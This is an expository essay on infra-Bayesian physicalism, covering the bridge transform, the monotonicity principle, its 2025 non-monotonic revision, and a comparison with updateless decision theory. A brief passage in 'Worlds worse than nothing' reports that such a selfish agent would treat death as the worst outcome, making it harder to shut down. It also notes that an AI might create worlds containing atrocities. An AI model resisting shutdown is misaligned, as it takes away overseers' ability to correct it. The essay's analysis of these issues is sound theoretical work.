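The theory starts with a finite set $R$ of programs whose outputs are symbols from a finite alphabet $\Sigma$. A computational universe is a function that assigns an output to every program in $R$, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all such functions. If $R$ contains two programs, P and Q, that return 0 or 1, there are four computational universes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. In 01, for example, P returns 0 and Q returns 1. Only one of the four is mathematically correct, but the agent may not know which. Programs that never halt also get an output in every computational universe, which does no harm because nothing the agent observes could contradict it.

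Each hypothesis also has its own set $\Phi$ of physical states, where a state can be a complete history of the universe. One hypothesis might describe atoms and another quantum fields. In a toy hypothesis, a state might specify only whether a screen shows 0 or 1.

The agent's belief covers computations and physics jointly. If the agent believes that a computer will run P and display the result, its belief allows the pairs "P returns 0, screen shows 0" and "P returns 1, screen shows 1" but not the two mismatched pairs. The agent does not need to assign a probability to either output of P.

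Such a belief is a set $\Theta$ of contributions on $\Gamma \times \Phi$. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1. If $\Theta$ contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one. The set is also closed and convex, so it contains all mixtures of its members. The expected loss under $\Theta$ is the maximum expected loss over the contributions in it.

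A physical history may settle some facts about program outputs and leave others open. Kosoy and Appel represent this with a set $\alpha$ of computational universes that the physical history does not tell apart. The facts on which all members of $\alpha$ agree are called manifest:

| $\alpha$ | Manifest facts |
|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | none |
| {00, 01} | P returns 0 |
| {00, 11} | P and Q return the same value |
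| {00} | P returns 0 and Q returns 0 |

A smaller $\alpha$ means more manifest facts. If all members of $\alpha$ agree on a program's output, the universe runs that program. If $\alpha$ is {00, 11}, the universe runs neither P nor Q, but something in it depends on whether their outputs match.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later version of the theory, uses the product 7 × 9 as an example. If one member of $\alpha$ gives the answer as 16 and another as 42, then nothing in the physical universe can depend on which answer is right, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out mentally or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

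### The bridge transform

The agent's belief $\Theta$ does not mention $\alpha$. The bridge transform adds it, turning a belief about pairs $(y, x)$ into a belief about triples $(y, \alpha, x)$, where $y$ is a computational universe and $x$ a physical state. A contribution $\theta$ on triples belongs to the transformed belief $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it meets two conditions:

- It gives weight only to triples in which $y$ is a member of $\alpha$. Kosoy and Appel write $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$ for the set of pairs $(y, \alpha)$ with $y \in \alpha$, so the condition is $\operatorname{supp}\theta \subseteq \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma \times \Phi$.
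- Take any function $s$ from computational universes to computational universes. Replace each $y$ with $s(y)$, discard the triples in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then drop $\alpha$ from the rest. The resulting contribution must belong to $\Theta$. In symbols, $\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\,\chi_{\mathrm{el}\Gamma\times\Phi}\,(s \times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta \in \Theta$ for every $s$.

The second condition means that if we replace the computational universe with any other member of $\alpha$ and keep the physical state the same, the agent still considers the result possible.

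In the example of the screen that displays P's output, a contribution that puts all its weight on "P returns 0, $\alpha$ = {0, 1}, screen shows 0" fails, because changing P's output to 1 gives "P returns 1, screen shows 0", which the agent considers impossible. With $\alpha$ = {0}, the contribution passes, because the same change takes P's output outside $\alpha$, so the triple is discarded and nothing is left to contradict the belief. The agent can therefore be sure that the universe runs P.

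Now suppose the agent believes the screen will show 0 whatever P returns. Changing P's output then causes no contradiction, so $\alpha$ = {0, 1} passes and the universe may not be running P. In Kosoy's informal summary to Filan, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program returned something else.

In intermediate cases the two possible outputs lead to overlapping distributions over physical states. Suppose a lamp can be green, amber or red:

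| Lamp | Probability if P returns 0 | Probability if P returns 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Amber | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The second condition lets us change P's output, so any weight on triples with $\alpha$ = {0, 1} must fit both columns of probabilities. For each colour, this weight is at most the smaller of the two probabilities, so the total is at most 0.6. At least 0.4 must therefore go to triples in which the universe runs P.

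Kosoy and Appel prove the general result for an agent that has no idea which of the two outputs is correct. If $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ are the two distributions, the highest probability that the universe is not running the program is

$$1 - d_{TV}(\phi(0), \phi(1)),$$

where the total variation distance $d_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Here it is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4. If the distributions are identical, the program may not be running at all, and if they do not overlap, it certainly is.

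The transform does not count how many times the universe runs a program. Kosoy argues that this number is not well defined. Two servers in separate rooms seem to run two copies of a program, but it is unclear how many copies run on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires.

An agent with several hypotheses applies the transform to each separately and then averages the results. Averaging first could lose information. Suppose the screen shows P's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another, each with probability ½. The universe runs P under both hypotheses, but in the averaged belief the screen has an even chance of showing 0 whatever P returns, so it no longer seems to depend on P.

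### Why exact probabilities will not do

The theory needs Knightian uncertainty about what programs return because, with ordinary probabilities, the transform implies that more or less every program is always running, as Kosoy has remarked.

The simplest case is a program whose output the agent is certain of, such as one that computes 2 + 2. The agent considers every other output impossible, so $\alpha$ cannot contain a universe with a different answer, and the program counts as running.

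Giving each output a probability of ½ does not avoid this. Let $a$ be the probability that the universe does not run P, and let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the probabilities that it runs P and gets 0 or 1. If we change P's output to 0 wherever $\alpha$ permits, the weight on 0 becomes $a + b_0$, which may not exceed ½. Changing it to 1 shows that $a + b_1$ may not exceed ½ either. Together these give

$$2a + b_0 + b_1 \le 1.$$

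But the three probabilities sum to 1, so $a$ must be 0. Only contributions whose total is less than 1 leave P idle.

This makes it look as though the universe runs more programs when the agent knows more mathematics. Kosoy and Appel discuss whether manifest facts are objective. They point out that the agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned a mathematical fact, the physical state of its memory depends on that fact. Another agent that knows what the first will learn should therefore agree that the fact will be manifest. They present this only as a possible answer and suggest trying to prove a theorem about when two such agents must agree.

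### Why the loss depends on computations

A loss defined on physical states would need a new domain for every hypothesis, which is the ontological crisis that de Blanc described.

Kosoy and Appel reject requiring every hypothesis to include a map from its physical states to a fixed set of states that the agent cares about, such as arrangements of paperclips. They argue that this would make some absurd hypotheses too simple. Their example is a law that doubles the fine-structure constant, a basic constant of physics, if all paperclips are red. Describing this law in physical terms would take many bits, because paperclips play no part in fundamental physics. But a hypothesis that already contains a map to paperclips needs only a few more bits to add the law. The map would also give agents in other universes a way to manipulate the agent's beliefs, much as in Christiano's argument about the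 universal prior.

Kosoy and Appel define the loss as a function $L(y, \alpha)$ of program outputs $y$ and manifest facts $\alpha$. The same loss function applies under every hypothesis, because $y$ and $\alpha$ have the same meaning whatever the physical states are.

The drawback is that the agent cannot care what a computation is made of. Filan described two worlds to Kosoy, one that runs on quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of a classical universe, and one that runs on classical mechanics and contains a simulation of a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that the loss function can't really distinguish them. Filan also asked about someone who wants chairs if the world is classical but sofas if it is quantum, and Kosoy replied that, in some sense, the theory does not allow such a preference. Kosoy considers this an advantage because the agent does not have to worry about whether it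 is in a simulation, but someone who wants real trees rather than simulated ones will consider it a defect.

### Selfish agents

A selfish agent cares about its own life, which the theory represents as a sequence of actions and observations. The agent knows its own source code $G$, and $G(h)$ is the program that calculates its next action after history $h$. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that its code responds to a red room by lifting the left hand, and then that it responds by lifting the right. If the physical world differs between these cases, the universe runs the agent with a red room as input, which is how the theory defines seeing one.

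Suppose an ordinary loss function $L$ assigns a number to every complete life $d$. Kosoy and Appel convert it into a loss on computational facts. A history is experienced if the manifest facts fix what the agent does at every point in it. The history must also agree with $y$ about any program whose result the agent has seen on its computer. If $X_{y\alpha}$ is the set of experienced histories, the new loss is

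$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha) = \min_{h \in X_{y\alpha}} \; \max_{d \text{ extends } h} L(d).$$

Each experienced history gets the loss of its worst possible continuation, and the agent's loss is the lowest of these numbers. For example, suppose a complete life lasts two days, and each bad day adds 5 to the loss:

| What the universe runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| The agent's first action, then nothing | 10 |
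| A bad day, then nothing | 10 |
| A good day, then nothing | 5 |
| A good day, then a bad day | 5 |
| Two good days | 0 |
| One copy with two bad days and another with two good days | 0 |

Dying after the first day is as bad as living through a bad second day, and if there are several copies, only the best life counts.

An unfinished life has to get the loss of its worst continuation because an experienced life always includes its own beginning. If an unfinished life instead got the average loss of its possible continuations, the agent's first action would have a loss of 5, the average of 0, 5, 5 and 10. A life of two bad days should have a loss of 10, but taking the minimum would give it the 5 of its first action. With the worst continuation, no beginning has a lower loss than a life that follows from it, so a single complete life gets exactly the loss that $L$ assigned to it.

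Taking the minimum ensures that an extra experienced history can lower the loss but never raise it. Kosoy and Appel have to require this of every loss function. In the discussion of the theory, Kosoy said that a sum over programs could also meet this requirement, but that a minimum seemed less "extreme".

Kosoy and Appel prove that this loss and the original $L$ evaluate policies the same way in an ordinary environment, where nothing simulates the agent in situations it does not encounter.

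### Unseen states, gliders and diamonds

An agent can also care about things it never observes. Suppose it waters a plant behind a locked door. The designer supplies a transition program that computes the plant's next state from its current state, the agent's action and anything else that might affect the plant. A separate rule determines what the agent observes in each state.

A history of the agent and the plant counts as real if it meets three conditions:

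- The universe runs the agent through its part of the history.
- The observations fit the states.
- The manifest facts include the result of the transition program at every step.

The loss is again the loss of the worst continuation of the best real history. If the universe runs only the first week of the plant's life, the agent has to assume that the plant fares as badly as possible after that.

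For an agent that likes gliders, the transition program is the rule of the Game of Life. A real history is a finite piece of the grid's space and time, with the states of its cells. The piece must include every earlier cell that could have influenced its later ones, and the manifest facts must include the results of applying the rule to those earlier cells.

Suppose the loss is 0 if a certain 5 by 5 block of cells contains a glider at step 100, and 1 otherwise. Influence spreads by one cell per step, so the block depends on 205 × 205 = 42,025 cells at the start. The loss is 0 if the universe computes what happens to some starting pattern of those cells and a glider appears in the block. If the universe never computes the block, the worst continuation has no glider there and the loss is 1. An animation that would look the same whatever the rule returned does not lower the loss, because it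 does not make the rule's results manifest.

Kosoy's 2015 glider agent valued every binary sequence in proportion to its weight under the universal prior. The infra-Bayesian physicalist agent instead needs the physical universe to run the Game of Life, but it does not care whether the computation happens in a laptop or in the motion of particles.

A diamond maximizer works in the same way, with a theory of physics in place of the Game of Life. The designer has to choose a theory in which "diamond" has a meaning. Classical physics could define diamond by its hardness and other properties, and quantum mechanics could define it by its molecular structure. These definitions might agree in our universe and differ in others. Kosoy and Appel say that neither definition is the right one and that the designer has to choose. The agent then wants the universe to run computations that simulate the chosen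 physics with plenty of diamond. Both a universe that really follows those laws and a sufficiently detailed simulation run such a computation.

The chosen theory may leave some events undetermined, because infra-Bayesian beliefs can include Knightian uncertainty about them. Kosoy and Appel leave open the problem of how to handle a theory that assigns probabilities to events.

To handle human preferences, they would replace the theory that defines diamond with the "theory of people" in our brains. Kosoy had earlier proposed something similar, replacing the Game of Life with people's own model of reality.

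### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can show for certain that the universe is running a program, but it can never rule out that it is running one. If we replace $\alpha$ in one triple of a contribution in $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ with a smaller set that still contains $y$, the transform's first condition still holds. The second condition then discards at least as many triples as before, so what remains is no larger. $\Theta$ contains every contribution smaller than one of its members, so the second condition holds too. The new contribution therefore also belongs to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, which means the universe might always be running more than the agent has reason to think.

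Kosoy and Appel want this property because a more detailed description of the world can reveal new computations. A description in terms of tennis balls leaves out whatever the atoms inside them compute. Kosoy told Filan that quantum fields might likewise have a finer structure that encodes suffering people, and that a physicalist agent could never rule this out.

Since the agent judges everything by the worst case, it cannot act on a wish that some program not run. For any loss function $L$, it behaves as if its loss were

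$$L_{\max}(y, \alpha) = \max_{\alpha' \subseteq \alpha,\; y \in \alpha'} L(y, \alpha').$$

$L_{\max}$ never falls when fewer facts are manifest. Kosoy and Appel therefore require the same of $L$ itself, and call this the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy gives the example of an agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Ignoring cases such as {00, 11}, in which programs are linked without running, the universe can run neither experience, red only, green only, or both. The principle imposes four inequalities:

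$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red}), \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{green}),$$

$$L(\text{red}) \ge L(\text{both}), \qquad L(\text{green}) \ge L(\text{both}).$$

The agent may prefer either room to the other, but it must rank running neither experience worst and running both best.

Suppose the designer wants the red room to be painful and the green room pleasant, and chooses losses that break these rules. The agent then acts on different numbers:

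| What the universe runs | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 10 | 10 |
| Green only | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The agent still wants to see the green room, but it would give up nothing to avoid the red one. Even if the universe runs neither experience, the agent has to allow for the possibility that the universe runs the red one without the agent knowing, so the agent's loss is already 10.

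### Worlds worse than nothing

Under the monotonicity principle, no world can be worse than nothing. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes the outcome worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters, and adding a separate world full of misery never makes things worse.

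People do not seem to have preferences like these. One reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death or the destruction of the universe. Kosoy and Appel call the situation odd and offer several responses, ordered roughly from most to least plausible.

Their preferred response is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists. Our evolution did not require us to be, and it took us centuries to stop treating human minds as special. We might then need a theory of agents that live in a physical universe but do not think of themselves as computations. Such an agent might have beliefs about which of several copies' experiences will be its own, a question that has no meaning for a physicalist.

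Another possibility is that the formalism is wrong. One could change it to keep only the contributions in which the universe runs as little as the agent's belief allows. Kosoy and Appel expected this to make learning harder, because making the original belief more precise would no longer always make the transformed belief more precise.

They also suggest that people who seem to prefer death to suffering may not be certain that death is the end. No living agent has experienced death, so an agent can always give some probability to an afterlife, which would make death better than the worst case. This could explain some choices, but it explains the preference by a belief that many people say they do not hold. Someone convinced that nothing follows death may still prefer it to years of agony.

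The last response is to accept the principle and its consequences. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still thought the conflict with human preferences was the strongest objection to it, and that every known solution meant accepting something strange.

Kosoy and Appel argue that the practical damage might be small. Suppose an AI learns a person's loss function and acts on the monotone version. It chooses wrongly if its only options are destruction and something worse, but by then something has probably already gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some terrible, though it usually has no reason to. But an AI that must compromise between Alice and Bob could make a separate world for each, and Alice's might contain atrocities against Bob. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that they may have missed other ways the principle could cause harm.

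### The 2025 version without monotonicity

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, develops the idea of keeping only the contributions in which the universe computes as little as possible. It starts from a computationalist hypothesis, which is a belief directly about pairs $(y, \alpha)$. As in the bridge transform, $y$ must belong to $\alpha$, and changing $y$ to any other member of $\alpha$ must give something the agent considers possible. An agent with such a belief cannot be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the universe computes it.

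In Kosoy's rough reading, this requirement means that if the output of P determines whether Q runs, then P must run too, and that if two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs both or neither.

The new version uses a "conservative" bridge transform to obtain such a belief from a description of physics. This transform applies the original one, keeps only contributions in which no weight could move to a larger $\alpha$ (that is, to fewer manifest facts), and then takes some further steps to make the result a valid belief. In effect, a program does not run unless the agent's belief contains a reason why it must. In the lamp example, the original transform allows any probability from 0 to 0.6 that P is not running, while the conservative transform makes it exactly 0.6.

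The agent can now be sure that some programs are not running, so the loss function no longer has to be monotone. The designer can use the intended losses for the red and green rooms unchanged, and the agent will try to avoid the red room. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about more than just the best life among them.

Part of the problem that Kosoy and Appel predicted does occur. Suppose there is one program, whose output is either 1 or 2, and only one possible physical state. An agent that considers every combination of computations and physics possible should be unsure whether the program is running. The conservative transform makes the agent certain that it is not. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it has only ruled out 2, but the transform makes it certain that the program *is* running, which it had considered impossible.

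With the original transform, ruling out possibilities never introduces a new one. Kosoy also thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects a limit on learning in the new version. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, which limits the performance guarantees anyone could prove for it. Nobody has yet proved such guarantees for physicalist agents, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this the biggest remaining gap in the theory.

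## World programs and computational facts compared

Kosoy worked with updateless decision theory for some time before developing infra-Bayesian physicalism. Throughout, Kosoy was trying to solve naturalized induction, the problem of finding a theory of agents that are part of the universe they reason about.

### Kosoy's path from one theory to the other

*Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* treats a program's intelligence as the value of a decision, "what should I program into my robot?" It is the utility to expect on the supposition that the robot contains that program. The calculation starts from an innate model, a rough picture of a universe with the robot in it. Because this model may be wrong, a hypothesis $H$ about the universe gets the weight

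$$2^{-L(H)}\left(1 - e^{-t(H)/t}\right),$$

where $L(H)$ is its length in bits, $t(H)$ is the number of steps for which it agrees with the innate model, and $t$ is a constant. If $t$ is 100, a hypothesis that departs from the model after 10 steps keeps about 10% of its usual weight, and one that departs after 1,000 steps keeps nearly all of it.

Kosoy called this only partially updateless, because favouring the innate model is already a kind of updating. The agent could handle counterfactual mugging, but not a version in which it does not exist in the universe where Omega pays. Kosoy soon revised the proposal to use the universal prior without this correction, partly because an agent that found an early violation of its innate model would have lost all grounds for trusting its own mind. This kind of trust also matters in the 2021 theory.

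In 2015, Kosoy, writing as Squark, asked what a theory of physics does for an updateless agent. Such an agent never discards the universes that its observations contradict, so a successful theory only simplifies its comparison of policies. The agent can treat universes where the theory fails as contributing a constant, and compare policies by their effects in the rest. It also needs weights for the possible initial conditions, since laws of motion do not specify how a universe began. Kosoy planned to describe the agent's place in the universe with a "Cartesian approximation", which separates the agent from everything else, but the 2021 theory removes that separation.

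Kosoy and Appel again measure the intelligence of programs, defining it as minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the program's own. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the intelligence is 10 with base-2 logarithms. They describe updateless decision theory as a tempting way to suppose that the agent follows some policy, but reject this approach.

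The documented connections are a shared author, a shared problem and an explicit disagreement. There is also an indirect connection, since Kosoy told Filan that when something predicts their choices, infra-Bayesian agents behave more or less as functional decision theory recommends.

Other similarities may be coincidental. For example, computational universes resemble Dai's vectors of execution histories, but Kosoy does not credit the idea to Dai and traces physicalism to earlier work on infra-Bayesian agents that have a computer to experiment with.

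### Programs on a list and programs that run

The theories differ in several respects:

| | Updateless decision theory | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences concern | how listed programs run | what programs return and which of these facts are manifest |
| Physics | one more program | a separate set of states for each hypothesis |
| A computation counts | because it is on the list | mainly because the universe runs it |
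| Supposing a policy | fixes the output on every input | fixes the output only where the agent's memories are real |
| Unknown mathematics | probabilities from $M$ | sets of possibilities without probabilities |
| Exact copies | count as the utility function specifies | count once |
| Limits on preferences | none | monotonicity |

The first and third differences are smaller than they look. The physicalist loss $L(y, \alpha)$ depends on $y$, which includes the outputs of programs that nobody runs. A designer could set the loss to 0 if the chess program returns 1 and to 1 otherwise. This loss doesn't depend on the manifest facts $\alpha$, so it satisfies the monotonicity principle. An agent with this loss would want the program to return 1 even if nobody ever played the game, as Dai's agent might.

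In Kosoy and Appel's own examples, by contrast, the agent cares whether the universe runs a computation. If someone cancels a simulation of the Game of Life, an agent with that program on its list loses nothing, because the program still has the same execution history. The physicalist glider agent may lose the only place where the universe would have computed those gliders.

Dai's agent could also care only about which programs the universe runs. It would have to determine this from the execution history of the physics program, so someone would have to specify when a collection of moving particles counts as running a program. Dai left that problem open, and the bridge transform is an attempt to solve it.

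Kosoy and Appel's main criticism of older theories is not a reason to prefer physicalism to Dai's theory. They object to agents such as AIXI, whose hypotheses predict the agent's own observations. If someone throws a towel over such an agent's camera, the agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever every pixel is black, because that condition takes few bits to add to a prediction about pixels. A physicalist gives this law very little weight because, like the law about red paperclips, it would take many bits to describe in terms of particles. The programs on Dai's list also describe worlds rather than observations, so an agent that weights them by length gives the law little weight too.

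The theory may not even need a separate set of physical states. Kosoy has suggested that it could omit this set as long as every hypothesis satisfies a condition based on the bridge transform, and the 2025 version starts from beliefs about computations alone. Kosoy later renamed the theory "formal computational realism" and remarked that it can be seen as a rejection of physicalism. On this view, a physical theory has meaning only when combined with beliefs about computable mathematics.

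One critic considered the theory a plausible guess but was not ready to believe that the universe has an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state. Kosoy replied that a philosophical claim is supported if it leads to an elegant theory that meets reasonable requirements. This is a reason to develop the theory, but it does not answer the critic's doubt about what exists. Dai's theory avoids the question by letting an agent care about mathematical objects whether or not they exist physically.

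### Copies and the agent's own choice

Kosoy holds that exact copies of a computation count once, though the number of copies can matter indirectly, for example when both take part in a larger computation. In Armstrong's ticket problem, where tails produces two identical people instead of one, an updateless agent pays up to 2/3 of a pound for the ticket if it adds up their gains and up to 1/2 if it averages them. A selfish physicalist also pays up to 1/2, because the two people are the same computation and so count as one life.

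The theories also differ in how they handle the agent's uncertainty about its own choice. The formulas that Kosoy used in 2014 and 2015 condition on the choice, which means dividing by its probability. In the physicalist formula there is no division. The loss of a policy $\pi$ is

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{(y,\alpha) \in C^\pi} \theta(y,\alpha)\, L(y,\alpha),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the contributions in the agent's transformed belief and $C^\pi$ contains the cases consistent with $\pi$.

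Suppose returning A leads to a loss of 4 and returning B to a loss of 10, and the agent assigns probability 0.9 to returning A and 0.1 to returning B. The formula would give 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for A and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for B, so the worse choice would look better because it is less likely. If the agent were certain of returning A, the formula would give B a loss of 0, an impossibly good outcome that Kosoy calls "Nirvana".

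The agent must therefore have Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour. Its belief must include a contribution with all its weight on A and another with all its weight on B, which gives the correct losses of 4 and 10. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024), which applies the theory to a quantum agent, describes this uncertainty as representing free will. This uncertainty removes the danger of dividing by zero, but the agent still needs a hypothesis about what would follow from each choice, which Dai also relied on $M$ to provide.

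### Real and fake memories

When an updateless agent supposes that it follows some policy, it fixes its output on every input, however it came to receive that input. Kosoy and Appel call this unfair because it makes the agent responsible for copies with fake memories. Their alternative, Definition 1.5 of the paper, fixes the agent's output after a history only if

- for every earlier action in the history, it is a manifest fact that the agent's program chooses that action at that point;
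- the results that the agent remembers getting from its computer agree with $y$.

If either condition fails, the supposed policy leaves the output open, and the agent assumes the worst about it.

A simulation can contain real memories. If a simulator starts the agent at the beginning of its life and shows it invented surroundings at every step, the universe computes each of the agent's choices, and the memories of those choices count as real. If the simulator writes an invented record of earlier choices into the agent's memory and runs only the last step, the memories are fake unless the universe computes those earlier choices somewhere else.

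Suppose an agent first goes left or right. A simulator then runs a copy that remembers going right, whatever the agent really did, and asks it a question:

```
def F():
    first = S("start")
    answer = S("start, went right, question")
    money = 100 if first == "left" else 0
    return money + (50 if answer == "yes" else 0)
```

The agent wants F to return a high number. Going left is clearly better, so the copy's memory is false. The copy may know this, either from a warning in the question or from checking its source code and seeing that it goes left.

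This discovery changes nothing for Dai's agent. The policy of going left and answering "yes" makes F return 150, so the copy should answer "yes". Under Kosoy and Appel's definition, going left makes the history "start, went right, question" unreal. The agent assumes that the copy answers "no" whatever the policy prescribes, so it expects 100 either way. It has no reason to choose "yes", although "yes" would earn another 50.

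Kosoy and Appel accept this kind of loss because they want agents that learn. No guarantee about learning is possible, they argue, if an agent cannot trust its memory. Imagine an agent that remembers trying two slot machines many times. Machine A paid $1 on 90% of tries and machine B on 10%. In one program these memories are correct. In another, a simulator has pasted them in and takes $1 from the agent if it chooses A. With equal weights, the expected values are

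$$\text{A: } \tfrac12 \times 0.9 - \tfrac12 \times 1 = -0.05, \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac12 \times 0.1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 0.05.$$

The agent chooses B. Longer experience doesn't help, because the simulator can paste in longer memories. In the first program the agent keeps choosing the worse machine forever, so nobody can prove that its results approach the best possible.

An updateless theorist can answer that B is the better choice by the agent's own weights. The agent loses money in one program to save more in another, and it cares about both equally. If the first program had more than 5/9 of the weight, the agent would choose A and act as if it trusted its memory. On this view, Kosoy and Appel obtain their guarantee by ignoring some consequences of the agent's choice.

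The answer is sound for someone confident in the weights. It is less useful to a designer who does not know which hypothesis is true and wants an agent that does well under any of them. However, Kosoy and Appel have not yet shown that their definition guarantees this. They call it tentative and cite one result in its favour, that it ignores what a policy prescribes after actions the policy would never take. All the theorems in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* hold under both the fair definition and the naive one.

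### Counterfactual mugging for a selfish physicalist

A physicalist can still pay Omega despite the rule about fake memories. The agent's life before the coin toss is the same whichever way the coin lands, so a copy that Omega tells the coin landed heads has no false memory of its own actions. The agent's policy therefore determines the copy's answer even if the coin landed tails.

The difficulty comes from selfishness. If the coin lands tails, Omega may predict the agent by simulating it seeing heads. The universe then runs the agent on that input, so by the theory's definition the agent has that experience. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that a selfish agent can incur the loss of a life that it lives only in such a simulation.

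Suppose the agent starts with $100 in its account, its loss falls as its final balance rises, and Omega continues the simulation until the copy has seen its own balance. If the agent pays, the real copy has $10,100 after tails and the simulated one has $0. The loss depends only on the best life, which is the real copy's, so the agent compares the same balances as Dai's agent and pays.

But suppose the account contains $20,000 if the coin lands heads and $100 if it lands tails:

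| Policy | Balance after heads | Real balance after tails | Simulated balance after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $19,900 | $10,100 | $19,900 |
| Refuse | $20,000 | $100 | $20,000 |

An updateless agent that cares about the real balances expects $15,000 from paying and $10,050 from refusing, so it pays. For the selfish physicalist, the best life after tails is now the simulated one. In both cases, the physicalist gets $19,900 if it pays and $20,000 if it refuses, so it refuses.

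Kosoy and Appel suggest two remedies but leave the details for later work. The first applies if Omega stops each simulation as soon as it has the answer. This leaves the simulated life unfinished, and the theory assigns it the loss of its worst continuation. If that continuation has a balance of $0, the real life is the best one again, and the agent pays. The second remedy is an unselfish loss function that counts only copies in "baseline reality".

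Dai's agent avoids the problem because its utility function refers to a particular variable in the program, the real account balance. If its utility function counted the best balance that any copy sees, real or simulated, the agent would refuse too. The refusal therefore comes from the kind of selfishness Kosoy and Appel define, not from their treatment of logical links between copies.

### Learning about computable mathematics

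Kosoy later described more precisely what a physicalist agent could learn. No agent can be sure of learning about the physical universe safely, because the universe may contain traps. For example, an agent that flips a switch to find out whether doing so is fatal may die before it can use the answer. Programs that halt are safer to study, since an agent with enough computing power can run them as often as it likes.

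Kosoy's agent has three parts. The Simulator runs programs as experiments. The Learner chooses the experiments and, when its training ends, writes a program that the Controller runs to act in the world. The agent keeps a fixed prior about how the physical universe depends on computations and improves its beliefs about what the computations return. As those beliefs improve, its plans approach the best ones under the fixed prior. Dai's agent similarly has fixed weights for programs and a mathematical intuition that can improve with more computing time.

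To make unlimited experiments possible, Kosoy ignores their side effects, including any direct contribution to the loss, as when the Simulator runs a program that contains a suffering person. Kosoy admits that this departs from strict updatelessness, and defends it with Yudkowsky's principle that a decision problem is fair if it depends only on what the agent decides, not how it decides. The defence is awkward in a theory that bases preferences on which computations the universe runs, because an agent's thinking is one of those computations. Kosoy replies that the loss does cover the program the Controller runs, and that the agent might be able to modify itself to make its own thinking safer.

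In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π, Kosoy expects an agent that learns this way to refuse to pay if Omega uses the same digit in every round, because the agent eventually learns the digit. If Omega uses a new digit each time, the agent should endorse paying, like one of the two logical-induction agents that Demski compared in 2017. Kosoy thinks this may resolve a conflict Demski noticed between learning and keeping one's original beliefs, but has not worked out how different a digit must be to count as new.
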